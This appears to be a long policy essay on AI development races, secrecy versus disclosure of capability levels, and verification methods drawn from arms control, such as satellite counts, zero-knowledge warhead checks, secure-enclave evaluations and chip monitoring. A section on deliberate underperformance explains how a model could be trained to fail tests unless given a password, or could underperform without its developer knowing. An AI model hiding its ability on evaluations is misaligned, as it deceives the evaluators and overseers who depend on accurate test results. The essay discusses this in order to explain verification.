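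At e = 0.8, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. A rival could shrink the lead this much by stealing methods that raise its own capability by 0.4. In the combination GAA described, visible levels let the leader adjust its precautions to its lead, and secret methods keep the lead from shrinking.

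If levels are private, the leader's choice depends on its own capability and not on its lead. The next table compares the risks at e = 0.8:

| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Lead | Risk if levels are public | Risk if levels are private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 25% | 33% |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 75% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 25% | 67% |

If levels are private and the leader does not suspect a theft, stealing its methods does not change the risk, because the leader does not know that its lead has shrunk. For a leader with a capability of 1.2, public levels are safer than private ones only if its lead is more than about 0.53. A weaker leader gains more from seeing its rival's level. A leader with a capability of 0.6 takes few precautions when levels are private, because it cannot tell that its rival is even weaker.

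### Races that luck can decide

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck and a weaker project sometimes makes the discovery first. They kept the same capabilities, safety levels and payoffs for two competing states, but made a higher score improve a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. A state whose score is k higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)).

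The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 each state has an even chance whatever it does. A state that is 0.2 ahead in score wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 73 per cent at m = 5 and 98 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

The difference matters most when two states know that they are equally capable. If the higher score always wins, both abandon all precautions because neither has a lead, and a disaster is certain. If luck also plays a part, a small cut in safety, x, raises a state's chance of winning by only mx/4. At a safety level of s, winning instead of losing is still worth es, and the cut still costs x/2 on average. Both states therefore stop cutting when s falls to 2/(me), or make no cuts if that is more than 1. At e = 0.9, each chooses a safety level of 0.11 at m = 20, 0.44 at m = 5, and complete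 safety at m = 2.

Public knowledge of capability levels therefore reduces competition between states that are far apart but leads close rivals to cut their precautions. When the race becomes less decisive, close rivals have much less reason to cut precautions, so the harm from public knowledge shrinks quickly. If levels are private, a weak state does not know whether it is behind, so it keeps taking risks. A less decisive race also gives this state a better chance of winning.

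Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44. Private capability levels were more dangerous than public ones when m was below about 6, and less dangerous when it was above. At m = 6, a state that drops all precautions still has a 99.8 per cent chance of beating an equally capable rival that takes every precaution. Public levels can therefore be safer even when dropping all precautions almost guarantees a win against such a rival, provided that small cuts in safety do not.

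The ranking will change at a different point for other pairs of values. The pair chosen here does not strongly disfavour openness. The risk for this pair in a perfectly decisive race is about 49 per cent under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, whether levels are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are usually less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235 ranged from one pound to 44 tons. They conclude that public levels are safer at this stage, and private levels are safer in the final stages of a race or when the field is well established. Switching from public to private would be hard, because rivals would still know the levels a project had published over the years. They also admit that m is difficult to measure. In AI, Mertens and colleagues found that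 computing power explains most of the progress at the frontier, which suggests a fairly decisive race, at least between developers with very different amounts of it, but the sudden gains from reasoning models suggest a less predictable one.

### When the loser's carelessness also counts

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Because a project that eventually loses may also run dangerous tests, Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety, with at least half the weight on the winner's.

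In the example with a visible lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and its rival chooses 0.15, just low enough to stop the leader from taking more care. If both choices counted equally, overall safety would be 0.45, so the chance of disaster would be 55 per cent instead of 25. It would probably rise further once the two had adjusted, because each would get only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so have less reason to take them. In the no-information case at e = 0.9, for example, states that share responsibility equally choose only 55 per cent as much safety as they would if only the winner's choice counted, unless the maximum safety level of 1 applies.

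In the other direction, the weakest states take more care if enmity is below its maximum, because their choices matter even when they lose. Moderately strong states then become the most dangerous, and they are more likely to win than the weakest. Overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that giving the loser more influence raises the risk whether levels are unknown, private or public. Their different view of openness therefore comes from the change to the winning rule rather than from the loser's influence.

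### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases. During the missile gap, hidden capability levels led the United States to race, but South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons without provoking rivals to do the same. In the other two cases, levels were public. The launch of Sputnik led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. Most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and have accepted a treaty instead of racing.

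The cases fit the model only loosely. In the model, a state that cannot see its rival's level still makes a sensible estimate of it, while the missile gap arose from a bad estimate. Buying more missiles and speeding up a satellite also differ from taking fewer precautions against an accident. South Africa had no close competitor in its own race, so its programme provides little evidence about two projects that are almost level. At most, the cases show that governments react to what they believe about their rivals, and they provide no measure of how safety changed.

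### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, who played in pairs. Each player represented a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

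The player who had advanced further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The risk of a setback was proportional to the player's share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game.

The prize made a small amount of recklessness very attractive because, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the smallest advantage decided the race. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always choose safe development earn 59 each. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, it wins outright with a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and its expected earnings rise to about 99.

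The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Their attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. In a version added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time.

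The findings about rivals are exploratory. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent choosing unsafely in the previous round. In a simple version of the analysis, this multiplied the odds by about 2.4, so a player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would do so about 70 per cent of the time.

The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind causes recklessness is weaker. In the most detailed version of the analysis, each extra step ahead multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 0.74, which would lower a 50 per cent chance to 43 per cent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the player's first choice in the game. It also applied only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. By the same estimates, players who had just made an unsafe choice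 were slightly more likely to make another the further ahead they were. In the simple version, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe development overall.

The experiment cannot show whether hiding levels makes a race safer, because both players always saw each other's progress and previous choices. A direct test would hide the opponent's progress from some pairs and the opponent's safety choices from others, then compare both groups with pairs who saw everything. Progress and safety choices would have to be hidden separately because a project could reveal its capability level without revealing how careful it is, and the experiment suggests that people respond more to a rival's carelessness than to its position. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game follow more extreme strategies than people do.

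### A leader that does not know it leads

GAA's reader objected that a leader unsure of its lead may cut safety anyway. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly allows for this, since a weak leader takes more risk when it cannot see that its rival is even weaker. But the model also assumes that every team knows the range of possible capabilities and estimates its chances correctly.

Real projects may be much more pessimistic. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. A leader that plans for the worst may treat any race as a tie. If it also believes that the higher score always wins, it will take no precautions, however large its real lead. In a less decisive race with m = 5 and e = 0.9, assuming a tie would lead it to choose a safety level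 of 0.44. If projects tend to overestimate their rivals, the case for private levels is weaker than the first table suggests. If they underestimate them, as Groves did with the Soviet Union, private levels may make them more careful than public ones would.

### Races that projects can agree to slow down

In both models the teams choose their safety level once, and somebody always builds the technology. Real projects can watch one another over several years and agree to slow down or stop. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can hinder such agreements.

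Suppose that two projects agree to go slowly for 24 months, and that each gains 1 unit a month more from keeping the agreement than from racing openly. A project that cheats gains an extra 3 units a month until the other finds out, after which both race. If the cheating stays hidden for L months, the cheater gains 3L and loses 24 − L, so it comes out ahead when L is more than six. Projects that can see each other's capability levels within six months therefore have reason to keep the agreement, but it breaks down if detection takes longer.

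More elaborate models support this reasoning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), others see firms' internal capabilities only after a delay.

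Rivals might also choose not to build the technology. In the post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher considers two sides that can each build superintelligence or pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. The post argues that this stops being true once a disaster is likely enough. If winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −9, a side that builds alone loses on average when the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If each side is confident that the other has paused, neither then has a reason to build.

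It is difficult for a side to be confident that its rival has paused. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent and losing to the rival lowers a side's payoff by 1, building alone is worth −1 and pausing together is worth 0. But if the rival builds, pausing is worth −2.6 and racing −1.8. A side should then pause only if it thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that its rival has paused too. Seeing the rival's capability level could help provide this assurance, a benefit that neither of the main models includes.

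### Moves outside the models

The reader who commented on GAA's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also doubted that any game-theoretic model could give reliable advice about espionage, because omitting "even one possible real-world move" could make it fail badly. Some omitted moves might be almost as dangerous as the disaster the model was meant to prevent. In the example with a visible lead of 0.6, the rival accepts defeat because losing is worth 0.15 to it and overtaking is worth no more. If sabotaging the leader had an expected value of 0.3, the rival would do that instead, and the calculation of the leader's safety level would no longer hold.

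Projects also have peaceful moves that the two models leave out. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Leaving these options out is a good reason not to rely on the models' exact percentages. Models are still useful, because informal arguments about secrecy also leave out moves, and it is often harder to see which ones. In their online summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warned against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

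Both models treat capability as fixed, which may be their most serious omission for the choice between hiding and showing levels. In these models, a project that sees its rival's level can change only how careful it is. It cannot work harder, raise more money or copy the approach that worked, although real rivals have done these things after seeing what a leader could do. In the example with a leader at 1.2 and a rival at 0.6, making levels public reduces the risk from 33 to 25 per cent. But if disclosure helps the rival gain more than about 0.07 in capability, the lead falls below 0.53 and making levels public becomes more dangerous than hiding them.

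## Proving a capability level without revealing the methods

A demonstration proves that a project has at least a certain level of capability. To prove that it has no more, the project has to let outsiders check for anything else it might have. To prove after Hiroshima that it had only a handful of atomic bombs, the United States would have had to open its plants and storehouses to Soviet inspectors, who would have seen American methods.

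Outsiders can come close to confirming an upper limit on a state's capability only by searching. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has a secret weapons site, equally likely to be at any of 100 places. If they search 50 places and find nothing, the chance that the site exists falls only to 33 per cent. After 90 places it is 9 per cent, and after 99 it is 1 per cent. Much of the reassurance comes from searching the last places, which are usually the ones the state most wants to keep closed.

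### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

By 2002 Iraq needed to prove that it had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), it had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. Iraq had hidden its uranium enrichment in the 1980s, and most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Because Iraq was so good at concealment, analysts did not expect to find direct evidence, and finding none did little to change their minds.

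Saddam's safety gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors out, whether or not it had weapons to hide. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was responsible for his personal security. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved places like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

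Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and that these would have prevented the war. The second claim is doubtful. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002, and Iraq let them into presidential sites. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded later that month. Some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, and inspections lasting less than four months could not rule out a hidden programme. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, established the ceiling only after the invasion, when it could go almost anywhere and question captured officials.

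### The trade-off between transparency and security

Iraq is one of several cases Coe and Vaynman use to explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to be transparent enough to make cheating unattractive and secure enough that the monitoring state does not gain by exploiting what it learns.

Suppose that a state gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. It expects no net gain from cheating if the chance of detection, q, is at least 0.6, because 30(1 − q) is then no more than 20q. Suppose also that inspections with a detection chance of q reveal information worth 50q to the other side in an attack, and that attacking without this information would leave that side 40 worse off. The other side then gains nothing by attacking if q is at most 0.8, so any q between 0.6 and 0.8 can support an agreement. If the same inspections reveal information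 worth twice as much, the upper limit falls to 0.4 and no value of q meets both conditions. If they reveal nothing useful, the states can raise q as far as necessary, so they can agree however tempting it is to cheat.

In a technology race, much of the exploitable information concerns methods.

The cases in the article mostly follow this pattern:

| Negotiation | Could rivals check compliance from outside? | Risk of admitting inspectors | Result |
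|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Inspectors unnecessary | Treaties without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | No | High | No agreement |
| SALT I, on nuclear missiles, to 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Inspectors unnecessary | Agreement without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | High | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Low, after changes to the plan | Treaty with inspections |

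Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so monitoring them required inspections. Britain refused these inspections, partly to hide how low its own military capability was. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of protection against Germany.

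The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The banned missiles were mobile, so satellites could not reliably count them. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. Its later plan allowed continuous monitoring of only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some violations might escape detection, because they needed only enough transparency to deter cheating and complete transparency would have revealed too much.

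These cases are good evidence that the trade-off affects negotiations, but weaker evidence of how often it prevents agreement. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but much of that spending would have occurred without the trade-off.

### Monitoring from outside

Satellites reveal little about methods because they don't require access to factories. They can count large, stationary objects, such as missile silos. SALT I, a freeze on nuclear missiles agreed between the United States and the Soviet Union, relied on satellite counts. Negotiations on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, before satellite surveillance was good enough.

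The SALT II treaty of 1979 also limited qualities that satellites could not measure. It allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, for instance, its launch-weight or its throw-weight (roughly the load it could carry) differed by more than 5 per cent from that of existing types. To check this, each side listened to the other's telemetry, the radio signals that send measurements such as acceleration from a missile under test to its engineers. Because telemetry can also reveal design details, the treaty let each side encrypt it, except where encryption would impede verification.

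This was an attempt to separate the capability level from the methods within a single radio signal, and it worked badly. The side running the test chose what to encrypt. If the other side complained that it needed a particular measurement, it would reveal which signals it could intercept and understand. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule but would not say which data it needed. The START treaty of 1991 avoided the problem by banning almost all such encryption and requiring the two sides to exchange recordings.

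SALT II also came close to turning a demonstrated minimum capability into a maximum. It barred each side from testing or deploying an existing missile with more warheads than that type had already carried in tests. The American Minuteman III, for example, had flown with seven, though the United States had never deployed it with more than three. Military planners are reluctant to rely on a load they have never tested, and missile tests were visible from abroad, so a missile's largest tested load was a fair guide to the most it would carry. This approach does not transfer well to AI, because a developer can run thousands of tests in its own building without outsiders noticing.

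### Intermediaries and information barriers

A state that will not let its rival inspect it may let in a third party that promises to report only whether the state is complying. This would remove the trade-off if both sides trusted the third party completely. But the inspected state may fear that spies have joined the inspection team, as reportedly happened in Iraq, and the rival may fear that the inspectors will not report what they find. Outside assessments of AI laboratories in 2026 depend on similar trust.

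An information barrier replaces the human intermediary with a machine that measures a warhead and shows the inspector only a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes two ways for the machine to decide which light to show. It can check agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a minimum mass of plutonium, or it can compare the object with a template, the measurements of a warhead already known to be genuine. Checking attributes is easier to arrange but easier to cheat, because the owner knows exactly how much plutonium it can remove before the light turns red.

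In either case the machine has measured the secret design. The design's owner has to be sure that the machine cannot store or transmit the data, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged the lights. More complicated electronics make it harder to satisfy both.

### A comparison that reveals nothing else

The 2012 paper proposed avoiding this problem by never measuring the secret. It used an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

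Glaser and colleagues illustrate this kind of proof with marbles. Alice has two bags containing the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. In private, she prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts those marbles. If each bag held 37 marbles and each bucket already held 5,412, he counts 5,449 in both buckets but cannot tell how many came from the bags.

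If one bag holds 37 marbles and the other 30, Alice could cheat by preparing a pair of buckets in which one has seven extra marbles to hide the difference. This works only if Bob leaves that pair unchecked, which has a one-in-ten chance. If they repeat the whole procedure, her chance of succeeding both times is one in a hundred.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The warhead's owner, the host, has to prove that an object is identical to a genuine reference warhead. The later version of the protocol works as follows:

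1. The two sides agree on the number of neutrons that each detector should record with nothing in the beam, say 1,191.
2. In private, the host exposes each detector to neutrons until it holds the difference between 1,191 and the number expected to pass through a genuine warhead at that point.
3. The inspector randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under inspection.
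4. The host puts both items in the beam, and each detector adds the neutrons that get through to its preload.
5. Both sides read the detectors. If both items are genuine, every detector shows about 1,191, exactly as if nothing had been there.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested this with patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. On their figures, a steel cube lets through about 31 per cent of the neutrons, or 374 of 1,191, so the host preloads 817 to bring the total to 1,191. If somebody secretly replaces the steel cube with an aluminium one, about 635 neutrons get through and the total rises to 1,452. Chance would change the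 count by only about 35, so the inspector would notice.

Philippe and colleagues tested one genuine pattern and four altered ones, each ten times. They could confirm the genuine pattern without learning its layout and could tell it apart from patterns that differed significantly. They used only one orientation and one neutron energy, so the experiment shows the principle works on simple objects, but not that the system could catch a carefully made fake warhead.

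Cheating is risky because the inspector chooses at random in step 3. Suppose the host has one genuine reference warhead and nine fakes, and prepares nine sets of detectors to match the fakes and one to match the genuine warhead. The host avoids any mismatch only if the inspector assigns the genuine set to the reference warhead, a one-in-ten chance. If the measurement misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second independent round reduces this to under 4 per cent. With one reference and one inspected item, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. A host that cheats may also reveal some of its warhead design, because mismatched detectors no longer give a flat reading.

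Other work relied at least partly on simulation. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the journal version of the proposal, calculated that the method could detect missing material. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated comparing hollow spheres of fissile material using slower neutrons, which nuclei absorb at characteristic energies. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) fed data from a real neutron beam into a simulation of a weapon core, with a filter to disguise the core's signal.

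The protocol needs at least one warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, for example one taken from a missile of the inspector's choosing. If that reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass. The protocol can verify a particular warhead without revealing how it is built, but it cannot show how many others the host has, so inspectors still have to search for undeclared ones.

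### Testing an AI model in a secure enclave

An AI developer wants to protect the weights and the code that runs the model. An evaluator wants to hide the test questions, because a developer that sees them may train later models on them and inflate the scores. An AI benchmark score is therefore less reliable evidence of a minimum capability than a nuclear explosion is. Companies can also inflate scores by choosing what to publish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory that privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the result of the best one. If random error typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will look about 20 points better than it is.

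Trask and colleagues propose running the test in a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check the fingerprint, then the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

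The software may contain secrets too. A developer can black out parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. An evaluator can do the same with its own code.

An early pilot in 2024 used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of test data. In the newer pilot, evaluators at AVERI, a non-profit institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, on unpublished questions about dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model on its own private questions. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure but give no scores.

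Such a test can show that a particular model has at least a certain level of capability, and it should reveal little about how the developer trained the model. The evaluators see the model's answers, and a rival with enough of these could use them for distillation, but a safety test needs far fewer answers than a distillation campaign. The pilot did not fully protect the evaluators, because Google could not replace all its proprietary code with code they could inspect, and its own services helped to verify the fingerprint. AVERI accepted these conditions. Testing the largest models would also require linking many enclaves together, which the pilot did not attempt.

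Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that evaluators have to know they are testing the right model. Evaluators could compare the fingerprint of the weights in the enclave with that of the model in use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that trusted hardware could also run tests at regular intervals during training to show how fast a model is improving.

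### Re-running part of the training

A developer could also prove something about how much computing went into a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses schemes in which the developer declares what its chips have been doing and a verifier re-runs randomly chosen parts. If the results do not match, the declaration is false. If 5 per cent of the declared segments are false, a verifier that checks 60 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that every false segment fails the check, but Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to detect fakes designed to pass.

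The verifier then adds up the computing time to see whether any is missing. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 97 per cent of them, 216,000 are still missing. That is far too few to train a leading model from scratch, but it could be enough to make an existing model much more capable. DeepSeek said that it needed only about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its existing language model into R1, which was far better at mathematics.

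Re-running the work requires the developer's code, data and weights, which contain most of its methods. It therefore needs a computing cluster that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cryptographers can in principle prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but for large neural networks such proofs have so far taken far more computing power than the computation itself.

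### Monitoring the chips

Other proposals reveal less about methods because they measure only how many chips a project has or how it uses them. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. If it replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. The proof fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it elsewhere.

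Power meters reveal little about the work, but a state could disguise one kind of work as another. Devices that intercept data travelling between chips would reveal much more, so they would have to analyse the data without exposing it. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not be efficiently combined with thousands of other chips to train a large model. Inspectors would not need to see any code.

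All of this gives a ceiling on computing power, which is only a rough ceiling on capability. If methods improve efficiency by a factor of 3.4 a year, as Mertens and colleagues estimated for progress shared across the industry, then in two years a fixed amount of computing will do what takes nearly 12 times as much now. To keep a ceiling on capability, an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit on computing or also restrict research into better methods.

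Most of the equipment does not yet exist in a form that governments could rely on. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the approaches they examined needed years of development. The exception was one design for a secure processor that checks an AI chip's work, which they thought engineers could build and test in under two years and add to existing chips. Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, the six together would miss one in 64. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a state that tightly controlled its staff could weaken all three layers that rely on people at once.

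### Deliberate underperformance

A developer might want its model to look weaker than it is, to stay below a legal threshold or to hide its lead. It could train the model to answer particular test questions poorly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that keeping the questions secret is especially important for preventing this.

Secret test questions give better evidence of a model's minimum capability than of its maximum. A developer that does not know the questions cannot inflate the score by training the model on the answers. But it can train the model to fail at a whole subject, such as breaking into computers, unless a user enters a password. An evaluator without the password would see only failures, however original the questions were. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge, in which case the developer would not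 know the model's maximum capability either.

Evaluators could look for hidden ability by training the model further on the subject or by examining its internal activity. Both require closer access to the weights than asking questions does, which makes a leak more likely. An enclave might allow such tests without exposing the weights, but Trask and colleagues only asked the model questions in their pilot.

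### Undeclared models

Even a perfect test covers only the model that the developer provides. To establish the developer's maximum capability, inspectors must also know that it has no stronger model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart would start by tracking chips from the factory, because few companies make the best ones. They think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, since a project can spread its training over many smaller sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide chips under the sea, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them. It is unclear whether anyone could build such sites large enough to train a leading model.

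Secret work on methods would be much harder to find than a secret attempt to reach a high capability level. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip, to work out about half of the new methods used in two leading models. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers who wanted to use their discoveries in a leading model would eventually need many more chips.

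Scher lists 28 possible ways to monitor AI research, and several depend on people instead of equipment. Governments could offer rewards and asylum to whistleblowers, or station inspectors permanently in AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978. These methods need little new technology, but a covert AI project might employ far fewer people than the Manhattan Project's 130,000, especially if AI systems did much of the research, and so have fewer potential informants. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request such an inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

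## What AI laboratories disclose about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for the news site Axios that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had offered the public, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the companies should keep their best models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

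Outsiders had a little evidence of what the unreleased models could do. Mills mentions that one of Anthropic's mathematicians had used an unreleased research model to help produce a proof he presented of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Unreleased models also caused some of the year's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These episodes show a minimum level of capability, but not how far the models are ahead of public ones across many tasks. The description "far more powerful" comes from anonymous staff, some of whom want development to stop and so have a reason to stress the danger. Anthropic also had a reason to seem far ahead, because it sold shares to the public for the first time that month.

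An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If such requirements apply only to releases, they widen the gap between internal and public models, because staff can keep using a model while customers wait.

### How long a model stays unreleased

Dates are better evidence of the gap than anonymous descriptions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, covered several models that Anthropic had not released in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that three of them finished training, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. METR published its assessment on 5 November, so the oldest was at least three months old by then. That minimum is at the lower end of Kokotajlo's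 2025 estimate of three to nine months.

A three-month gap also represents a larger difference in capability than it used to. If Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, as METR estimates, they now gain as much in three months as they once did in 5.7 months. But the time since an unreleased model finished training can overstate the gap between the best internal model and the best public one, because a developer may never release that model but still release a later one that is just as good.

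In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. He points out that a public release takes a lot of work that doesn't help a laboratory's own research. The developer has to build filters against misuse, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and train the model for jobs such as making slides. Releases may also become unpopular if each new model threatens more people's work. And a company that expects to make most of its money by reaching superintelligence first gains less from selling its present models. These are predictions about incentives, and laboratories also have a reason to release models, since they need revenue to pay for their chips.

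### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the closest thing so far to a test of whether an AI laboratory can show its capability level and pace of progress while withholding its methods. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

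Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for internal models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained them, and data on computing power, headcount and how much employees used AI. Anthropic refused a few requests because it thought the information too sensitive. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it neither requested nor received access to them.

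Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said it would not surprise them if the rate were actually 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

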